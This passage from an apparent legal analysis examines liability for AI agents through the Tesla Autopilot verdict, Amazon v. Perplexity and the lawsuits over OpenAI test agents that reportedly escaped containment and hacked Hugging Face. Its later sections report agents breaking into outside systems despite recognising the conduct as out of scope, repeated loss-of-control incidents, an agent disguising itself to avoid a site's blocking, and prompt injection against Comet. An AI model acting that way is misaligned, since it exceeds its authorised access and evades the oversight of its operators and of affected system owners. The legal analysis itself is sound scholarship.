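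Tesla's total is 5.7 times its share of the compensatory damages. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, that would be the right amount if Tesla expected to be held liable for about 18% of the harm its design caused. The jury did not make this calculation. Nobody knows the real percentage, but Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that crash suits against Tesla often end in dismissal or settlement and rarely reach a jury.

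### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The reduction would leave Tesla owing about $170 million. Tesla had also argued to Bloom that the Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of its compensatory share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. A pre-trial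 agreement limited punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which compensatory damages count. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla counts only its own share, while the plaintiffs count the whole compensatory award, which would put the $200 million in punitive damages within the limit.

Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the company is being punished for offering one safety feature without adding others, and that manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. Liability could have that effect, since a carmaker that offered no driver assistance would have faced no claim about where drivers used it. But Tesla could have kept Autopilot available on highways and blocked it on Card Sound Road. Whether that would have made driving safer overall depends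 on how much Autopilot helps attentive drivers on rural roads, and the two sides disagreed about its safety record.

### Nearly eight years from recommendation to verdict

Restrictions on Autopilot had been proposed before McGee bought his car. In 2016 Joshua Brown died while using Autopilot in another Tesla. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended that makers of Level 2 systems limit their use to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. The board sent its report to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond.

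| Date | Event | Time since the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | NTSB issues the recommendation | – |
| April 2019 | McGee's crash | 1 year 7 months |
| April 2021 | Benavides's family sues | 3 years 7 months |
| December 2023 | Tesla recalls cars with Autopilot | 6 years 3 months |
| August 2025 | Verdict | 7 years 11 months |
| February 2026 | Bloom upholds the verdict | 8 years 5 months |

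(Bloom's order dates the recommendation to 2016, the year of Brown's death.)

The verdict came more than six years after the crash. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, $243 million in August 2025 was worth about $114 million in September 2017, when Tesla could have acted on the recommendation. Tesla also could not have known then that a jury would award so much.

Tesla's main relevant change was its 2023 recall, made after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Cummings thought these changes would probably have prevented McGee's crash, because the car would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot that day. But Tesla did not restrict the system to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA later opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate and noted 20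 crashes that had happened since.

The recall came 20 months before the verdict, so the regulator is more likely to have caused it. The lawsuit may have added some pressure, since it had been pending for more than two years by then. Tesla says that NHTSA rejected the NTSB's recommendations in 2020, which gives it an argument for having waited. But the crash happened in 2019, so Tesla could not have relied on that decision at the time.

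### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the tendency to blame human operators for accidents in systems they only partly controlled. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and shields the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to take over when their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

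McGee fits this description only in part. Nobody disputed that he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds before it happened, so it was reasonable to give him most of the blame. But NHTSA found that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to trust it and did little to keep them attentive. The maker of a system shares responsibility for its supervisor's lapses if the system makes them more likely.

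The jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee, which saved Tesla about $86 million in compensatory damages. If the same split applied to every crash, a precaution that prevented $100 of harm would save Tesla only $33 in compensation, even if every victim sued and won. The punitive damages outweighed this discount, bringing the total Tesla owed to nearly twice the entire compensatory award. If the Eleventh Circuit removes them, the presence of a nominal supervisor will have cut what Tesla owes by two-thirds.

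Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) notes that the jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla even though it found the driver primarily responsible. The two findings are compatible because the fault percentages divide the blame for one crash, while punitive damages depend on what Tesla knew and decided about all its cars. A company could bear a small share of the fault in each of many accidents and still have recklessly ignored the danger that contributed to them.

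Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* suggests that blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries. One verdict under appeal is weak evidence for that, and two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023. Who the victims were may also explain the different outcome. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a commentary on Bloom's order, describes Benavides as the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. An inattentive driver who sues is partly asking to be paid for his own mistake, but Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car.

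### How far the case applies to software agents

The comparison with agents is strongest when a developer knows what its agent is meant to do and could use software to restrict it to that. Tesla stated the limits on its system's use in a manual, much as PocketOS put its rules in written instructions to a model. A court that followed Benavides could ask why a booking agent's developer told users to keep the agent away from other people's reservations when the developer could have blocked its access to them. Evidence that a competitor already blocked such access would help the plaintiff, as the Cadillac example did here.

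An agent's logs can contain evidence similar to McGee's strikeouts. If they show that users approve almost every request within a second, the developer has reason to know that users are not really checking. The developer would then find it harder to argue that the confirmation step was adequate and the user was to blame. It could respond by asking for approval only for serious actions, or by blocking the riskiest actions altogether.

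But Tesla could have used the same map for every driver, while an agent's scope changes with each task. Deleting a reservation may be what one user wants and a serious mistake for another. A developer can enforce some general limits, but the deployer often has to set the rest by choosing which accounts and systems the agent can reach.

People harmed by agents will usually have a harder time in court, too. The economic loss rule does not block claims for death or injury. Damages in the millions can also pay for lawyers and experts through years of litigation, but the owner of a deleted database may recover only a few thousand dollars. Someone suing over an agent might also first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product, a question Bloom did not have to decide about a car.

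The Benavides family knew almost at once whose car had caused the crash, and the car had recorded its warnings to the thousandth of a second. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent may have neither advantage. Even in this case, the evidence was hard to get. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom, who presided over the trial, sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had denied having some of the crash data, but an outside researcher recovered it. Two months earlier, Tesla had pointed out that Judge Bloom had rejected the plaintiffs' accusation that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. The researcher could recover the data because he or she had a physical car to examine. An agent's records may exist only on its developer's servers, and the developer may delete them before anyone knows to ask for them.

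## Amazon v. Perplexity: an agent on a site that refused it

McGee exceeded limits that Tesla wrote, but in Amazon v. Perplexity the limits came from Amazon, which had neither built nor deployed the agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts, but Perplexity did not comply. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, but it never took effect, and an appeal court overturned it in August.

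The dispute was about Amazon's refusal to allow Comet on its site, not about whether Comet obeyed its users. An agent can do exactly what its user asks and still enter a system whose owner has refused it. Whether the agent is in scope then depends on whether the user's permission is enough without the owner's.

### How Comet shopped

Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step.

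Amazon's terms allow AI agents only on the public parts of its site and require them to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Browsers usually identify themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, making its assistant look like a human customer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon had refused permission before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, sent a formal demand on October 31, and sued four days later.

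Such a string would have given Amazon its own way to stop the assistant. Comet's users could presumably halt it whenever they liked, but a stop control for users does not necessarily let anyone else stop an agent.

### The injunction

Amazon sued under two computer-access laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is mainly a criminal law against hacking, but victims can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A similar California law covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission.

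Perplexity argued that its users had given permission. Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in PPC Land, *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, 2026). She relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that users' consent did not entitle a company to keep using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

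Amazon met the $5,000 threshold because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and Chesney counted that time as loss. A site can therefore meet the threshold by paying staff to keep an agent out.

To get an injunction before trial, a plaintiff must also show that it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour an order. Chesney found such harm mainly because Perplexity had made clear it would carry on. She barred the company from sending its agents into Amazon's password-protected systems and ordered it to destroy the customer data they had collected there.

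McCarthy's *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* criticises the ruling for ignoring what was new about the case. Judge Chesney did not consider whether an agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant who has borrowed a password. She reasoned that preventing unauthorised access serves the public interest. This reasoning leaves the site free to decide what access is unauthorised.

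### Who accessed Amazon

The Ninth Circuit paused the order eight days later. Perplexity's main argument on appeal was that it had not accessed Amazon's computers at all, because none of its own had ever connected to them. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia.

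On August 4 the court accepted Perplexity's account. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and direct the assistant, but they never contact Amazon, so Perplexity is not the one accessing it. Neither is the assistant, because the CFAA applies to persons and the assistant is a tool. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon. The judges also noted that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. The California claim failed for the same reason.

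The court found that Perplexity never accessed Amazon's site, so it did not need to hold, and did not hold, that a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that agents with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a site's servers, could still create liability under both laws. But the court's reasoning could leave a gap if an agent broke into a system unasked, because the agent is not a person, the developer may not have accessed anything, and the user may not have had the intent that the CFAA requires.

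Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court eleven days later. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something that server evidence contradicts. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, it will undermine the fact that decided the appeal. None of the claims has gone to trial yet.

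### When the user says yes and the site says no

Suppose Maya asks a browser agent to buy a $60 kettle from a shop where she has an account. The shop's terms ban agents from customer accounts, and the shop has told the agent's developer to keep it out. The agent buys the right kettle at the right price.

| Party | Legal exposure | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Breach of the shop's terms; she also owes the price of the kettle | Perhaps her account; almost nothing in damages, since the shop made a sale |
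| Developer, if the browser runs on Maya's computer | Probably none under the CFAA in the western states; possible contract and tort claims | The shop's provable losses, and perhaps an injunction |
| Developer, if the browser runs on its own servers | The same claims, with a much greater risk under the CFAA | The same, with a stronger case for an injunction |
| Shop | Probably none for refusing the agent | The expense of blocking agents, and lost advertising |

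Maya is the easiest to sue because she accepted the shop's terms, but in practice a shop gains little by suing its own customers over purchases like a kettle. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its user terms. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring hacking claims against users.

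A contract claim against the developer is harder unless the developer accepted the terms itself. The shop could argue that the developer induced Maya to break her contract, or interfered with the shop's computers. The second claim, called trespass to chattels, is weak in California, whose Supreme Court held in Intel v. Hamidi (2003) that unwanted messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer system or impair how it works. A developer that wins on the CFAA can still be liable for breach of contract. hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won an appeal on the CFAA, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2022 it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

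The two developer rows describe the same purchase, with the same consent and the same refusal, so the easiest way for a developer to reduce its liability is to move the browser onto the user's machine. That doesn't make the agent respect a site's limits. OpenAI's Operator, which bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers and so would have had a weaker defence than Comet.

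Fowler's egg purchase was the opposite case, because the grocer was willing to sell but Fowler had not agreed to buy, and a confirmation step would have prevented it. That step would not protect the shop in Maya's case, because she would approve. Protecting the shop requires an agent that identifies itself and leaves when the shop refuses it.

### An injunction compared with damages

Chesney issued her order 125 days after Amazon sued, while the Benavides family waited more than four years for a verdict after filing suit. Amazon also had to prove very little loss, but Perplexity told the court that an injunction would make it lose users, market share and its lead in AI shopping.

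To illustrate why that difference matters with invented numbers, suppose an agent earns its developer $2 million a year on a site that spends $50,000 a year trying to block it. Even if the site sues every year, always wins and collects at once, the developer pays $50,000 a year and keeps the agent running. An injunction costs the developer the whole $2 million. Under an injunction, the probability of enforcement still matters, but the size of the plaintiff's loss hardly does. Being unable to pay damages also gives the developer little protection, because a start-up with no money can still switch off a feature, and defying the order would be contempt of court.

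An injunction also requires a company to change how its product works. Perplexity would have had to make Comet stop at Amazon's login page for every user, much as the German court's order required Aesthetify to keep its chatbot from repeating a claim. Plaintiffs have also sought injunctions against OpenAI.

But an injunction has to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so a court can order an agent off Amazon though it can hardly order it to "stay in scope". Developers can comply by blocking one web address, without training the model to defer to anyone. An injunction also guards only against future harm. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), the US Supreme Court refused one to a man whom police had put in a chokehold, because he could not show that they would probably do it to him again. The stranger who lost a place in the fitness class would have the same difficulty, whereas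 Amazon could show that Comet would be back the next day.

Speed also raises the risk of error. Chesney refused to make Amazon post a bond, a sum set aside to compensate Perplexity if the order proved wrong. Perplexity had asked for $1 billion, based on its market value. The Ninth Circuit paused the order, so Amazon gained nothing from its quick win. Without the pause, Perplexity would have lost almost five months of shopping on Amazon under a ruling that was later overturned, and would probably have had no way to recover its losses.

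### Security or advertising

In the invented example, the site could also charge the developer almost $2 million a year for permission, although the agent costs the site only $50,000. In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called this kind of veto a property rule and contrasted it with a liability rule, which would let the developer proceed if it paid for the harm. A veto is valuable to a company with a business to defend, whether or not the agent is dangerous.

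Perplexity's appeal accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). An agent with a precise shopping list ignores advertisements, and Amazon's advertising brought in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon disputes the accusation and says it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience", FindLaw reports. Mozilla joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) on Perplexity's side, even though its browser competes with Perplexity's. The Ninth Circuit, too, thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice.

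Amazon had real security concerns. Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers, and in October 2025 researchers at Brave, another browser maker, disclosed that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. This is dangerous when the agent can spend money from a logged-in account. But under Amazon's terms, even a secure agent that identifies itself can't enter customer accounts, and the injunction would have had the same effect. An order requiring Comet to identify itself and protect account data would have dealt with much of the security problem and let people keep using it to shop.

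Amazon has since used its own technical controls against a bigger company, Meta. In September 2026 it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon's objections again mixed the two motives. Amazon said that Muse appeared to store customers' passwords, which Meta had already denied being able to see, and that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A site can impose a block like this without a judge or anyone else having to weigh its reasons.

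### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed taking much of that decision away from the largest sites. His AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), introduced in July 2026, would require them to let users delegate their access to registered agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. His office's summary, *AI AGENT Act*, presents the bill as a way for start-ups to compete with the biggest technology companies. Sites could still set security conditions and cut off malicious agents, but they would have to report refusals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could review them.

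According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill is written for agents that enter through a separate interface and does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser. Comet works in this second way, so the bill might not resolve Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

In exchange for access, agent providers would owe their users duties like those of a trustee, and no contract could waive those duties. Agents would have to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and keep auditable records in real time. The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek civil penalties, possibly for each user affected. Those penalties could apply to mistakes too small for users to sue over. Providers that pass an outside certification would be presumed to comply.

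The bill would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop technical standards for giving agents limited permissions and revoking them. A user might allow an agent to spend up to $100 at one shop for a week, and withdraw that permission at any time. The shop could check the limits and whether the permission was still valid. Its software could then enforce the limits and stop the agent once permission was withdrawn, even if the model failed to follow its instructions.

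The bill has no rule for who pays when an agent with valid permission makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's provider. Under the current text, the FTC might fine the provider for ignoring what its user expected, while leaving the user to dispute the charge with the hotel. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, which could still add a rule.

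## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had authorised this. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI built the agents, chose their task and ran the test, so it can't point to users who directed them, as Perplexity could when users sent Comet to Amazon. Because OpenAI was both developer and deployer, a court would also have no second company to share the damages. Air Canada and Aesthetify paid for what their chatbots did, though they probably couldn't retrain them. OpenAI can change both how it trains a model and where it lets the model run, so liability should be more likely to affect how agents are trained in this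 case than in the others.

By mid-November, a nonprofit, the state of California and a coalition of campaign groups had filed lawsuits, but Hugging Face had not. None of the suits has reached trial, and their claims are still allegations.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred what would be OpenAI's simplest defence in a civil case, that the agents acted on their own. Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* also gives, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or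 virtual surroundings. It therefore covers both a chatbot on an airline's website and hundreds of agents in a laboratory.

The section began as Assembly Bill 316. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the bill's sponsors as the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, which were presumably thinking more about chatbots and social media than about agents that hack. The Assembly passed the bill 70 to 1 in May 2025. An earlier draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, covered only defendants who "developed or used" AI. Legislators added "modified", which extends the bill to firms that customise somebody else's model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Civil Code to address Artificial Intelligence defences in civil actions*, the Senate amended the bill on September 2 to clarify which defences and evidence it did not affect, and the legislature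 adopted it a week later. It became law in October.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and show that somebody else was partly at fault. So a developer can argue that the loss had another cause, that no reasonable person would have expected it, or that the victim's own security was poor.

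How narrow the section is depends on how courts separate autonomy from foreseeability. A company may not argue that the agent decided by itself to hack Hugging Face, but it may argue that nobody could have expected the hack, and the same witnesses could give the same evidence for both arguments. A judge might let a jury hear how the model behaved while instructing it that the model's autonomy is not a defence. The section also creates no new claim, and a company that took reasonable care can still defeat a negligence suit. The section should matter most where liability depends on whose act caused the harm, as when a deployer argues that its agent had strayed outside the scope of its work.

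Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. The agency confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A company in that investigation would be unwise to argue that its agents acted on their own. But the chairman's view doesn't bind a court, and victims can't themselves sue under the FTC Act. Since the Supreme Court's decision in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the agency has also had fewer ways to make a company pay for a first violation.

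### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026, less than three months after the break-in. The suit relies mainly on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. The law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it.

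Amazon lost its appeal because the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's assistant as a tool and the person using it as the one accessing the site. That reasoning hurts OpenAI, because if an agent is only a tool, somebody must be using it, and in July that could only have been OpenAI. California's courts are also free to interpret the state law differently from a federal court.

The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem for LASST. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group alleges knowledge in two ways. One is that the agents themselves knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems. LASST cites an independent report by METR, a research nonprofit, which found reasoning in which some agents recognised that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If that reasoning is accurate, the agents resemble Alice's assistant in the Singapore hypothetical,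 which knew her rule and set it aside.

A court would then have to treat what the agents knew as what OpenAI knew. Courts attribute employees' knowledge to the company they work for, but an agent is not a person and has no knowledge in the legal sense. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but a plaintiff still has to prove each part of the claim, including what OpenAI knew.

LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined willful blindness as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. A California court could use a looser definition, but it would still need evidence of what people at OpenAI believed.

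The most useful evidence may be a sequence of dates. According to LASST, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents moved against Hugging Face on July 10 and 11. If so, OpenAI knew that something had gone badly wrong and carried on. That falls short of knowing that its agents would probably break into another company. OpenAI could say that it found a fault, fixed what it could see and restarted in good faith. The sequence would make a much better case for negligence, which requires no knowledge at all. (Federal hacking law, which requires intentional access, would be harder still to use.)

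LASST's second argument avoids the problem. California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful or unfair, and a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. Lotz reports that LASST calls it unfair for OpenAI to make outsiders bear the harm from its unsafe decisions, which is the economist's usual complaint about harm that a company doesn't have to pay for. The group refers to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, much as the Hand test does.

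### Whether LASST can sue

The Penal Code lets the owner or lessee of a computer system or its data sue over a break-in. LASST is neither, so it is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. A private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident.

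California law supports this claim. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that the staff time a doctors' association spent responding to an insurer's policy could count as a loss, as long as the time served the group's existing mission and was separate from preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that LASST exists to bring cases like this one and would have briefed people about AI incidents anyway. LASST would probably have done worse in federal court, since the US Supreme Court held in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024) that an organisation does not gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

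OpenAI can also argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST chose to incur its own expenses. Section 1714.46 allows this argument about causation.

### An injunction without damages

LASST asks for an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents, and for its lawyers' fees. It does not ask for damages. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can get only injunctions and the return of money that the defendant took from them.

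Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Axios that he hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. The proposed wording may not do that. It largely repeats what the law already requires, and judges are wary of such orders because they don't tell the defendant what to change. It also keeps the word "knowingly", so OpenAI could deny having broken the order if agents escaped again and nobody at the company noticed, which would give it one reason to monitor its agents less closely.

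An order about the testing process could be more useful. A court could forbid OpenAI from restarting a test after an escape until someone outside the project had found the cause. It could also require OpenAI to keep a named person on duty who could shut a test down, and to promptly warn any outsider whose systems the agents had touched. Compliance would be easy to check from records. A judge might still hesitate to supervise a laboratory's engineering, especially at the request of a group that had itself lost only some staff time.

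OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the break-in "a serious incident" and said the company had acted in response, but he described the suit as "completely without merit".

### People v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't need to show that anyone diverted staff time. He opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The suit appears to be the first by an American state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the break-in. In September Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop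 OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

Bonta argues that the break-in was an ordinary failure of care. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models had strong hacking abilities and behaved unpredictably, yet removed safeguards from them that it keeps on its public models and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" over the following weeks that agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources.

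The allegation that there were warning signs counters in advance the foreseeability defence that section 1714.46 leaves open, because the alleged signs closely resemble the harm that happened. A developer whose agents have already escaped has more reason to expect another escape than one that knows only that agents may misbehave in some way.

OpenAI can reasonably defend the missing safeguards. Testers have to remove the filters that make a model refuse in order to learn what it can do, and a developer that never did so would release models without knowing how dangerous they were. A ruling that made such tests too risky could leave the public less safe. But removing the filters makes an escape more harmful, which under the Hand test justifies spending more on containment. A longer pause after July 5 would have delayed OpenAI's research by some days, which looks like a small burden compared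 with the chance of a break-in at another company.

OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This helps the company against LASST, because people who didn't know about the access could hardly have caused it knowingly. It hurts the company against the state, which is complaining about poor oversight. It also shows the limits of interruptibility, since OpenAI could presumably have shut the agents down at any time but had no reason to try until it heard from Hugging Face.

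Bonta alleges that OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian's report of this figure doesn't explain what the incidents were, so some may have been trivial. The complaint also mentions similar attacks, discovered later, on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information.

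### Nuisance and misleading claims

A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers a whole community or many people, such as a polluted stream. Public officials can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to remove it, a remedy called abatement. California courts have extended the concept to products. In People v. ConAgra (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, even though they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million.

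ConAgra helps Bonta because it depended on what the companies knew about a general danger, so the state may not have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about this particular break-in. It is harder to show a continuing danger to the public, because Hugging Face is one company and the attack ended after about two and a half days. Bonta answers that OpenAI is still testing more powerful models, that the 80 incidents show a pattern, and that anything connected to the internet could be attacked next. If a court accepts this, nuisance law could come to govern much of the work of securing frontier models. Courts in other states have resisted expanding nuisance law. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, for example, refused in 2021 to treat the sale of opioids as a public nuisance.

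The unfair competition claim is more conventional. According to Bonta, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure conditions and under constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies. A company that breaks such promises can be liable for misleading people even if no agent escapes.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its business practices, pay civil penalties and, as Boone reports, give up any profits from the practices at issue. The penalties could be very small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and only public prosecutors can collect it. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is $200,000. LASST puts the number of agents involved in the break-in at about 700, and if the court counted each of them, the maximum would be about $1.75 million,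 still a small sum for OpenAI.

For misleading statements, however, California courts can count a violation for every person who received one. In People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 a violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If OpenAI's assurances misled a hypothetical one million Californians, the maximum penalty, at $2,500 a violation, would be $2.5 billion.

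OpenAI's financial risk from the state's lawsuit comes mostly from what it said about its agents. It could reduce that risk by containing its agents better, or far more easily by saying less about safety. Only the order to change its practices would deal with the agents directly, and OpenAI could satisfy even that by isolating its tests better, without the court having to consider whether the next model is any more willing to stay in scope.

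### OpenAI's answer to the state

Boone reports that Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that all the major AI developers have recognised. If OpenAI did what careful competitors do, it can argue in court that it met the industry's standard, as it argued against Walters. But a danger that every major laboratory has identified is plainly foreseeable, and Learned Hand's tugboat case shows that a whole industry can be careless.

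Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Many of these changes came before either suit. As at Replit and Railway, public embarrassment probably did more than any court to prompt them, though OpenAI must have expected lawsuits by then.

The two sides disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. Pusateri said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also reports an allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knows about.

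### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The trade publication Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. Like the state, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

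| Suit | Defendants | What the plaintiff wants | What would have avoided the suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | OpenAI | An order against unauthorised access | Keeping the agents out of other companies' systems |
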